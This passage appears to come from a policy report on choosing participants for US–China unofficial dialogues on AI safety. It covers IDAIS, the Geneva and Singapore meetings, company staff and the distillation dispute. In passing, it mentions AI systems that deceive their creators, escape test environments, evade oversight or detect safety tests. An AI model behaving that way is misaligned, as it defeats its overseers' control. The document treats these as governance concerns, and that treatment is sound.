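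Their governments moved much less. Disarming Conflict noted that in June 2011 the two serving foreign secretaries committed to pursuing new measures to manage their nuclear arsenals, as the Ottawa group had been urging. But the next official round disappointed both sides. They renewed a 2007 agreement on nuclear risks for five years and made no progress on anything new, according to the Atlantic Council (2012). Neither government seems to have taken up the Siachen plan.

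The University of Ottawa describes many of the dialogue's 70 or so participants as former power-holders who "still have the ears of their successors". Jones says the group passes on its ideas quietly, so it may have had influence that outsiders cannot see. On the public record, though, agreement between retired officers was a poor guide to what their governments would do. The officers may have been right that the Siachen plan was militarily sound, but they no longer had to defend it to a prime minister or to voters.

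### Serving advisers outside the bureaucracy

Some people advise a government without working for it full time. A professor might teach and also sit on a committee that reviews AI policy four times a year. The committee seat gives the professor regular access to the government without an obligation to defend every official position. But the professor may not be free to repeat what the committee discussed, and can lose access when the term ends or a new minister replaces the members.

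When a professor also sits on an advisory committee, other participants may not know in which role they are speaking. The convener should agree on the role with the adviser beforehand, check whether the committee has rules about foreign meetings, and have the adviser explain their role on the first morning.

Good evidence about committee members in these dialogues is scarce. Wheeler describes a related group, the researchers at China's Academy of Military Science, who write reports for the body that commands the armed forces, draft speeches for military leaders and help write defence white papers. One of them, Major General Yao Yunzhu, was a frequent and especially knowledgeable participant in nuclear dialogues. These researchers belong to the military, so they have less freedom than a professor on a committee, but their example suggests that a convener can usefully ask what an adviser has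 drafted or reviewed in the past year and who read it. Some committees exist mainly to lend famous names to decisions that officials have already made, and a seat on one of those gives an adviser little influence.

### Do independent experts speak for nobody?

Independent experts, such as university researchers and think-tank scholars, have more time than officials and can criticise any government, but they cannot say with authority what a government would accept. They have access only if somebody in office wants to read their work or take their calls. In principle that access can outlast an administration, although the Pentagon's treatment of think tanks shows that experts can also lose it.

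In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded in July at a UN conference on AI and security, Ryan Hass asked how to answer people who doubt that anyone outside government can advance these discussions. R. David Edelman of MIT defended non-government participants. Both men are former officials, and Edelman had spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue after leaving government.

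Edelman answered that unofficial participants can look for places where two countries' policies might overlap while both governments keep "total deniability". They also have more time. Officials cannot hold a hundred hours of discussion or write a fifty-page study on every part of a problem, so they rely on outsiders to do this and perhaps find more creative options. Edelman conceded that Track II can never have better access than official talks, but hoped it could offer better ideas.

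The objection to independent experts is that they can agree easily because they represent nobody. If five American and five Chinese scholars agreed that each country should let the other inspect its largest data centres, none of them would have to persuade the US Senate, a company with trade secrets or the Chinese military. A negotiator who read their statement would know that the scholars favoured inspections, but still wouldn't know whether Beijing would allow one.

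Edelman compared Track II to the UN's groups of governmental experts, whose conclusions governments are also free to ignore. The comparison only partly meets the objection, because governments nominate those experts and so have some stake in what they produce, whereas the ten scholars did not need to be nominated by anyone.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what officials want from the meeting. If they need a workable definition of "loss of control", they can judge a scholar's draft on its merits, regardless of whom the scholar represents. But representation matters a great deal if they need to know what the other government will accept. After Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in 2013, many Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue told the Americans they would recommend official talks, but China kept refusing. One Chinese participant later explained that Beijing "was not listening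 to us", meaning the experts. Those participants were apparently sincere, and some were well connected, but their support did not predict Chinese policy.

### A decision rule

A convener can start with what a particular seat at the table is for, and then check whether the candidate can really do it.

- Prefer a **serving official** when the discussion depends on current policy, or when official talks are close enough to take up the result. The official's agency should approve in writing first, and the government should be willing to let the other side treat the official's remarks as hints.
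- Prefer a **retired official** when participants need to know how a government would react to a proposal and serving staff cannot say. The person should have left recently or still get calls from people in office.
- Prefer a **serving adviser** when a government is still writing its policy and the adviser's work reaches the people drafting it.
- Prefer an **independent expert** when the problem is technical, or when it needs criticism that people with government ties would soften. Before the meeting, the convener should find at least one official who wants to read the result.

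For an American convener planning a dialogue with China on AI incidents in late 2026, this suggests filling most of the American seats with recently retired officials from both political parties and independent technical experts. Serving officials can supply questions beforehand and hear the answers in their own offices. If the Pentagon approves an officer, the convener should still have a retired officer ready to travel, because the approval may not last until the meeting.

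## Inviting eminent scientists

Most independent experts struggle to get an official's attention, but officials will usually make time for a Nobel laureate. A famous scientist can therefore give a dialogue some access to governments without holding a government job.

Eminent scientists also make it easier to recruit other participants. Suppose a Chinese university receives a letter inviting one of its deans to a private meeting with Americans about AI. Nobody in the international office has heard of the convener, and the official who approves the trip could get into trouble if it goes wrong. If a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, has signed the letter, the official has a respectable reason to say yes. The dean will probably be keener to go, too.

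Famous signatories also get a public statement noticed. In October 2026 about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce AI safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The News International's headline named only two of them, in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). Hinton, of the University of Toronto, has a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award, and Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, has a Turing Award.

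### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Hinton and Bengio also belong to the best-known dialogue built around famous scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio started it in 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who worked on the first meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and became independent in late 2024.

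The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The participants warned that future AI systems might escape human control and asked governments to create an international process to coordinate on advanced AI (the text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI development. It said nobody should build systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists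 Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

Six months later, in Venice, the participants called AI safety a "global public good". They wanted international arrangements for AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and more research into how to check those guarantees. Policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined on the second day. Futurism criticised the statement as vague about the risks.

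The fourth round, in Shanghai in July 2025, was mostly about AI systems that deceive people. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners in the event. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* noted that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly treated the dangers as future ones. But in Shanghai the signatories wrote that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Afterwards they again met senior Chinese officials and executives.

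The most recent round, held at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, covered AI-enabled attacks by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. The participants predicted that within a year people with very few resources would have some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have. Their recommendations, published in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), are much more specific than those from Oxford. For example, they call for governments and developers to agree on the level of hacking ability at which a model must be tested before release, and to put that threshold into a legal compact. The signatories also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

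### Who signed the statements

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 58 different people across the first four rounds, 25 of them based in China. The table gives their numbers by round, place of work and type of job.

| Round | Signatories | Had signed before | Based in China | Based in the US | Technical researchers outside companies | Company staff and executives | Governance scholars, policy people and nonprofit staff |
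|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | 19 | – | 4 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| Beijing 2024 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 7 |
| Venice 2024 | 31 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 13 | 2 | 16 |
| Shanghai 2025 | 32 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 17 |

Several people have more than one job, so the last three columns involve some judgement. The American figures include the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The organisers list her at Johns Hopkins University in every round, although she was at the University of Toronto when she signed in Beijing. Zhang Ya-Qin helped convene the Venice meeting but is missing from its list.

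The number of signatories rose from 19 to 32, but the number of technical researchers among them hardly changed. Most of the growth came from people who work on law, policy and international relations, and from nonprofit staff, including the organisers' own. By the Shanghai meeting, technical researchers outside companies were a little over a third of the signatories. IDAIS has become a mixed group, though it still presents itself as a meeting of scientists and puts the famous ones at the top of its lists.

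Chinese participation jumped at the second round, partly because the meeting was in Beijing, where Chinese company heads could attend more easily. But 11 people based in China signed in Venice, so location can't fully explain the increase. Yao and Zhang may have persuaded colleagues to come, or Chinese institutions may have relaxed after the first statement caused no trouble, but the lists don't show which.

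Of the 58 people, 28 signed more than once and six signed all four statements: Yao, Bengio, Russell, Hadfield, Heide and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. Returning signatories made up just under half the list in Beijing and about two-thirds in Shanghai. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed in Shanghai, saw the meeting there as a sign of growing consensus among leading experts. The 11 people who signed for the first time partly support that view, but the convener chose them, and the other 21 had already signed at least one earlier statement.

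Signing a dialogue's statement doesn't prove that someone attended. Hinton's trip to Shanghai in July 2025 appears to have been his first visit to China, yet his name is on the Beijing statement from 16 months earlier. He presumably took part remotely or signed afterwards.

### How close Andrew Yao is to China's leaders

Yao is probably the most valuable name on the IDAIS lists for anyone hoping to reach the Chinese government. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) described "a clique of elite scientists with the Communist Party's ear" resisting calls to develop AI as fast as possible, and called Yao the most prominent of them. In July 2024 he said that AI was a greater existential threat to humans than nuclear or biological weapons.

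The public record of Yao's contact with Xi Jinping is more limited than this suggests. In June 2024 Xi answered a letter in which Yao had described his 20 years of teaching and research at Tsinghua. Xi praised his work and encouraged him to help China become self-reliant in science and technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024). A personal reply from Xi is a mark of political standing, and it would make any Chinese university more comfortable about sending someone to a meeting that Yao supports. But Xinhua's account of the letters does not mention AI safety.

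Yao's best-documented meeting with a senior leader was in July 2025, just before Shanghai's World AI Conference. Yao, Hinton, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The official summary reports general remarks about balancing development with safety. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the danger of losing control of AI in his meetings with officials, because he discussed it repeatedly in his public speeches that week, but nobody has published what he told them.

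There is better evidence that Yao and his colleagues helped build an institution. In February 2025 several Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American government AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits it to a small group of well-connected experts, including Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. All three have signed at least three IDAIS statements. The paper draws on dozens of interviews. A Chinese planning official later publicly confirmed that the association has government support.

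CnAISDA's powers are modest. It mainly represents China abroad and, unlike the British institute, does not appear to test models itself. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supports it largely because China wants a place in international discussions. By mid-2025, they had seen no substantial change in domestic safety policy.

Zheng Nanning, a former university president, was the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. He is on none of the four lists, and he first spoke publicly about advanced AI escaping human control three months after the briefing. A convener who had looked only for well-known advocates of AI safety would have missed him.

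Xi mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in July 2026, for the first time on record. His remark may not reflect Yao's influence, because a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion published by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, doubted that Xi meant what AI safety researchers mean. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before had used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that prominent Chinese computer scientists and policy advisers began to discuss these concerns publicly around 2020, three years before the first IDAIS meeting, so the concerns did not reach China through IDAIS.

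### Little sign of access in Washington

IDAIS's accounts describe meetings with senior Chinese officials after both rounds in China, but no comparable meetings with senior American officials. IDAIS has met twice in England, twice in China and once in Italy, but never in the United States. No participant in the first four rounds is listed with a US government affiliation.

Yao has a political position in China that neither Hinton nor Bengio has in the United States. Both work in Canada, and their fame does not oblige an American president to listen to them. A dialogue with Turing Award winners on both sides can therefore look balanced even though its ideas reach Beijing much more easily than Washington.

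Less famous people may explain the American position better. In April 2026, days after the London round, three American researchers and policy practitioners spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI. They wrote in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they had found a basis for structured dialogue. They did not need a Nobel laureate to get those conversations, although one might have helped them meet a Politburo member.

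### What Pugwash suggests

IDAIS participants wrote in Beijing that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to prevent a thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents IDAIS as a successor to the Pugwash Conferences, which shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize and which the article credits with contributing to arms control treaties.

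Pugwash was attractive because scientists from hostile countries could claim to be working from the same facts. An earthquake looks the same on a seismograph in Moscow and in New York, so physicists could work on sealed seismic detectors without first settling their political differences. Guest and colleagues recommend the same spirit of shared inquiry for AI dialogues, partly because it makes the dialogues look less partisan.

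But Pugwash scientists were less independent of politics than this suggests. The Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expected the same imbalance between Chinese and American participants in AI dialogues. The IDAIS lists support this expectation. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed in Beijing. The academy, which arguably has no American equivalent, is a quasi-government body funded by the central and city governments, and it has built some of China's advanced models.

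This imbalance doesn't ruin a dialogue, and during the Cold War it sometimes helped American scientists reach leaders in Moscow. But the American participants should not treat an eminent Chinese scientist as simply a private individual. The scientist may believe a statement and still have had to consider how a ministry would receive it.

The scientists' prestige also didn't protect Pugwash from suspicion in Washington. The Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of looking soft on communism, and a modern administration could likewise avoid a group that meets senior Communist Party officials. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people from other countries, so that the dialogue doesn't look like a private arrangement between Americans and Chinese, and taking money only from sources that neither side considers partisan.

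IDAIS has done both to some extent. People based in Canada and Britain signed all four published lists, and people based in Singapore signed two. The Safe AI Forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. The example of IDAIS doesn't independently confirm that the advice works, because Heide helped write the guide before running the series.

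### Why fame is not enough

A great computer scientist may know very little about how governments work. The London signatories wanted thresholds for testing AI models written into a legal compact. A Turing Award winner can judge whether a threshold makes technical sense, but can predict no better than a well-read journalist whether the US Senate would approve the compact or which Chinese ministry would enforce it. Other participants may not point this out, because people hesitate to correct a Nobel laureate even on subjects they know better than the laureate does.

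Organizers can address this by inviting policy specialists as well as scientists, as IDAIS has done. Fu Ying and Xue Lan can tell the group a good deal about Chinese policymaking. The American policy specialists include Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment, but the lists show no American with a recent job in the White House or a federal department, so the approach has worked better on the Chinese side. For a dialogue on reporting AI incidents, a recently retired National Security Council official would be more useful than a fourth Turing Award winner.

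### The famous advocate

Some eminent scientists now have public positions as well known as their research. Suppose a convener invites Hinton to a private meeting on how the American and Chinese governments should warn each other about AI incidents. Hinton has just joined the call for an international body with the power to enforce safety standards. A journalist learns of the meeting and reports that "Hinton's group" is in talks with China. Another participant, a former Republican official, supports a warning system but thinks an international regulator would be a disaster. The official then has to explain to friends in Washington why they shouldn't be worried, and may decide it's easier to withdraw.

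Leaving Hinton out also has drawbacks. Strong concern about AI may be the reason a busy scientist gives up three days for a dialogue, and a convener who excluded everyone who had publicly stated an opinion would lose many of the people officials want to meet.

Bengio's career also suggests that an advocate can take on a more neutral role. Besides speaking out, he chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular survey of the scientific evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) involved more than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. When he said in Transformer's article *Yoshua Bengio* that efforts to reduce the risks were lagging, readers could see that he was giving his own judgement alongside the report's findings.

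A dialogue of 20 people has no such panel to protect it, so the convener needs simpler rules. It helps to agree before the meeting who may speak for the group, and to publish a statement only if the participants want one. Hinton can then campaign for a regulator and also discuss warning systems in the dialogue without committing the retired official to anything.

### Room for working researchers

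Famous scientists can also take up places and speaking time that researchers with more recent practical knowledge need. The lists only partly support this worry. Three of the 58 signatories, Hinton, Yao and Bengio, have won Turing Awards, but the Shanghai list also includes several less senior researchers from Chinese universities and laboratories. Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, has signed three times.

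Junior researchers may hesitate to disagree with eminent scientists, and a list of participants doesn't show who spoke. If Geoffrey Hinton says a proposed test for deceptive AI is useless, the student who designed it may not argue. A convener can reduce this problem by having the most junior researchers present first and moving some technical questions to small groups without the eminent scientists.

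IDAIS does not have to do everything, because working researchers can also meet elsewhere. In 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries to agree on priorities for safety research, as *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes. It held a second exchange in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants including Pan Xudong, a Fudan University researcher who had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, and a Huawei employee. A meeting of that size is too big for a frank discussion of government policy, but researchers like Pan can discuss tests there with people who run them.

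### What a signed statement can achieve

Publicity for a dialogue's statements does not show that they influenced policy. After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a credible source when writing policy and regulations. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports the remark but names no regulation. Zhang is well placed to hear about such use but is also one of IDAIS's founders. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, lists two IDAIS statements among its references, which shows only that the ITU knew of them.

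It is more tempting to credit the London statement with influencing the official AI talks. In April 2026 the participants urged the United States and China to prevent terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyberattacks. In May, Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted the talks to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", almost the same subject in the same words.

The timing fits, but there are other explanations. A Tsinghua institute posted the London text on 27 May, about two weeks after the Beijing summit, so Bessent would probably have needed to hear about it privately. The Institute for Security and Technology also points to a Wall Street Journal profile from late April that described an administration effort already under way to monitor catastrophic misuse of AI. By then the danger was obvious to many people who had never heard of IDAIS. To credit the dialogue, someone would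 need to find an official who got the idea from a participant and used it.

A stronger argument for signed statements is that they can change what other people feel able to say. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a short statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Singer and colleagues argue that leading Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China by signing it and attending Britain's AI Safety Summit. A junior official who warns about losing control of AI might sound eccentric, but the warning is safer to give when China's only Turing Award winner has put his name to it.

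This effect is plausible but hard to separate from everything else that happened in AI that year. It will probably weaken as statements multiply. In 2026, the London declaration came out in the spring, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted its *Rome Declaration* on AI and nuclear weapons in July, and the call from 400 researchers followed in October. An official who has already read three warnings from famous scientists may learn more from a two-page note on which office should answer when China phones to report an AI incident.

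A famous scientist does not need to write that note. A convener could ask Yao or Bengio to sign the invitation letters, open the meeting and later take the results to a minister. The convener could give most of the two days to people who have tested models or handled security incidents.

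## Inviting staff of AI companies

Many of the people who have tested the most capable AI models, or responded to their failures, work for the companies that built the models. A convener who wants their knowledge also has to deal with their employers, which have an interest in protecting secrets and selling products.

### Why companies matter more than they did in nuclear talks

The scientists at Pugwash discussed weapons that belonged to governments. They could suggest a better way to detect a test explosion, but only a government could agree to stop testing. But private companies build most of the leading AI models, and they largely decide for themselves how to test a model, when to release it and how closely to monitor it afterwards.

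Companies also know things about safety that they haven't published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including during safety tests. But probably only the developers know how often the supervising systems miss something.

A company can act on what it learns without waiting for a treaty. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit the history of their conversations with its Claude models, because it believed that others were trying to extract the models' reasoning. If Anthropic's staff returned from a dialogue convinced that the company should report incidents sooner, it could change its own procedures just as freely, but it couldn't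 promise what the US government would do with the reports.

The Carnegie Endowment calls frontier AI companies the world's foremost experts on their own products. It wants the US government to use the companies' expertise in talks with China while staying aware of their interests. This is also sensible advice for a convener.

### What researchers, policy staff and executives can offer

Chinese participants might ask whether an American company could tell its government within a day that one of its models had escaped from a test environment.

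A safety researcher at the company would know how the escape would show up in the monitoring data and how many false alarms the team investigates each week. Researchers can usually talk about published work but need permission to discuss unpublished work. They can't commit the company to anything, though they may be able to run an experiment that another participant suggests.

Policy staff would know which agency the company would call and what it has already told regulators. They also tend to know exactly how much the company is willing to say, so they are unlikely to reveal a secret by accident, but also unlikely to admit that the monitoring doesn't work very well. They can take a proposal to the right people at the company and come back with an answer.

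An executive can decide on the spot to disclose something, and can promise that the company will make the call within a day, but a board or a new chief executive can drop that promise. Executives also tend to know less about the details, and journalists are more likely to take an interest in their meetings with Chinese officials.

For most dialogues a researcher is the best choice, with a colleague from the policy team if the subject is reporting to governments. An executive is worth inviting mainly when the participants want to ask for a specific change in company practice.

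### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In July and October 2023, staff of American AI companies met Chinese experts in Geneva. The meetings stayed secret until the Financial Times disclosed them in January 2024. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that specialises in conflict regions, led the talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

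OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent scientists and policy specialists. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest technology companies, did not take part. Neither did Google DeepMind, although it had been briefed on the talks, DailyAI reported.

The participants discussed the risks of AI, including misinformation (Firstpost, 2024), and how to encourage more investment in safety research. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that the White House and officials from Britain and China were briefed before the meetings. That probably made it easier for the companies to attend, because their staff could not easily be accused of acting without their government's knowledge.

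Nobody seems to have published an agreement, a joint paper or even a list of the individuals who attended, so the conversations have no known results.

No major Chinese developer was in the group, although one source told the Financial Times that the world could not establish standards for AI safety without an agreement between "this group of actors". If the participants had agreed that companies should test every new model for a particular danger, the OpenAI staff could have taken the idea to colleagues who run such tests, but the Tsinghua professors would first have had to persuade a company. The absence of Chinese developers would matter more now, because models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, trail the best American ones by only 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks.

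### Company staff in Singapore

Company staff have also joined the Singapore exchanges on safety research, which are larger and much more public. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the report of the April 2025 meeting, names people from six American AI developers but none from a Chinese company that builds leading models. The Chinese participants came mostly from universities and state-backed laboratories. In May 2026, five Chinese companies took part.

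| Company | People named in 2025 | People named in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Adam Kalai, Johannes Heidecke | Katherine Lee |
| Anthropic | Erik Jones | Matthew Jagielski, Gabriel Nicholas |
| Google DeepMind | Dennis Duan, Noah Goodman, Jong Lee, Anu Sinha | Mary Phuong |
| Meta | Elizabeth Hilbert | Summer Yue |
| Microsoft | Vidhisha Balachandran, Besmira Nushi | Tori Westerhoff |
| xAI | Dan Hendrycks | – |
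| Alibaba | – | Liu Dapeng |
| Ant Group | – | Yang Xiaofang |
| ByteDance | – | Sunny Yuqing Sun |
| Huawei | – | Xiao Yajun |
| RealAI | – | Tian Tian |

The two reports list employers but not job titles. Of the people in the 2025 column, only Hendrycks returned in 2026, listed under the Center for AI Safety. The exchange has therefore given company staff little chance to build relationships like those that took several years to form in the nuclear dialogues.

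A mostly academic committee circulated a draft before each meeting and revised it after participants commented in writing and in person. Contributors in 2025 spoke for themselves, not their employers, and both reports leave out research on AI policy. This probably made it easier for employers to let staff take part. An OpenAI researcher could, for example, support more work on tests that a model can't recognise as tests without taking a position on chip exports.

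Both reports examine what safety work rivals can share with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus do when they exchange information about aviation safety. One example is a risk threshold, the level of danger at which a developer must take precautions. The 2026 exchange also produced a companion report on AI agents that draws on developers' accounts of their own practices. Its topics include limiting an agent to the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

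Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write the 2025 report, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris AI summit had left a false impression that people disagree about AI safety. But competitors can easily agree on research priorities, because doing so doesn't require anyone to spend money or delay a product. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A convener shouldn't assume that a company will follow a recommendation just because one of its researchers helped write it.

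### Chinese developers and their ties to the state

The Singapore lists include no one from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.AI, which make some of China's best-known models. Alibaba seems more used to these meetings. Fu Hongyu, who runs the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute, appeared in *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's CISS, among guests with "extensive experience in Track II dialogues". They discussed, among other subjects, what people from industry can contribute first-hand.

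Company staff also signed three of the four IDAIS statements covered earlier. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) found that senior people at American AI companies had repeatedly warned of catastrophic risks. Guest and Williams knew of fewer such warnings from Chinese company leaders, apart from corporate signatures on the Beijing statement and a few examples that Concordia AI had collected.

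Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to government, and these ties extend to companies. An Alibaba employee may therefore be almost as careful as an official when discussing government policy. The same ties may help the employee get a message to a ministry.

Contact with Chinese AI companies also makes American employers nervous. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back from blacklisting DeepSeek, which had allegedly helped China's military and intelligence services, to avoid raising tensions. An American company's lawyers might still refuse to let its researchers spend two days with DeepSeek engineers. Some Chinese company staff also face limits on foreign travel, so a convener may have to invite someone from a state laboratory instead.

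Chinese companies could start with a narrower subject. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents. It suggests that international industry groups invite Chinese companies into their existing discussions or set up separate ones, particularly on content provenance, which means showing where text or a picture came from. It also recommends talks between governments and companies on technical standards for reliability and testing. Discussing how to label AI-generated pictures would let engineers get to know each other before they discussed a subject as sensitive as losing control of AI.

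### Commercial secrets and know-how

Guest and Williams worry that a dialogue could spread knowledge about how to build AI systems with dangerous abilities, and that participants could reveal how capable a country's or a company's systems already are. Companies also have ordinary commercial secrets to protect, such as what they plan to release next.

Safety knowledge is hard to separate from knowledge about building better models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the answers they prefer. This can make the model less likely to help a criminal, but it also makes it a better product. Research into how models work internally began partly for safety reasons, and it seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

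Participants may reveal secrets on purpose, because they think openness builds trust, or without noticing. For example, a researcher might explain that a test for deception stopped working when the company's newest, unreleased model began detecting it. Everyone in the room would learn something useful about testing, but the Chinese participants would also learn about the model's abilities.

Guest and colleagues recommend setting rules against sharing technical details and choosing participants who are likely to follow them. Even a brilliant engineer is therefore a poor choice if they can't resist explaining how something works. The convener can ask people who have attended earlier meetings with a candidate whether the candidate followed the rules.

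Employers will want to know what their staff will discuss. Guest and Williams list subjects with a low risk of leaks, such as the lessons companies have learned from outside audits, ways to notice that a system is behaving abnormally, and tests for abilities that could help a model escape oversight. A company's lawyers can approve an agenda restricted to subjects like these. The convener should get the approval in writing and ask for a particular person, because a company left to choose may send a lobbyist.

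### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distilling American models without permission on a huge scale.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House took up the complaint in April. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably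 knew what the companies were doing, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

The Associated Press (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July, the ministry denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the statement under the title *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

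By mid-October the United States had not blacklisted any of the companies over distillation, but the dispute was increasingly harming them. In late November, Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American officials have a reason to press on, because distillation could let Chinese developers get around the limits on chip sales, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) noted.

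All this gives lawyers on both sides a reason to keep company staff from attending. An Anthropic researcher who talked to a Moonshot engineer over dinner might later have to explain the conversation to colleagues investigating Moonshot.

The quarrel also makes it awkward to discuss one of the best safety subjects, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Bengio and colleagues want developers to keep this reasoning honest and readable so that people can check it for signs of trouble. But Anthropic believes distillers are trying to get this reasoning, among other things. The company might let a researcher describe what its monitoring looks for, but not show anyone an example.

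Contact between American and Chinese AI companies has continued so far. Anthropic and OpenAI staff took part in the Singapore exchange three months after the February accusations, alongside people from five Chinese companies. But those five included none of the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and the exchange took place before the American agencies named Alibaba. A convener planning a dialogue on AI incidents should keep distillation off the agenda and avoid inviting anyone who works on the accusations or on the defence against them.

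### The call for a slowdown and the suspicion of self-interest

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would take similar steps.

Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. But he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" and called for continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reported that Amodei also wanted Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad.

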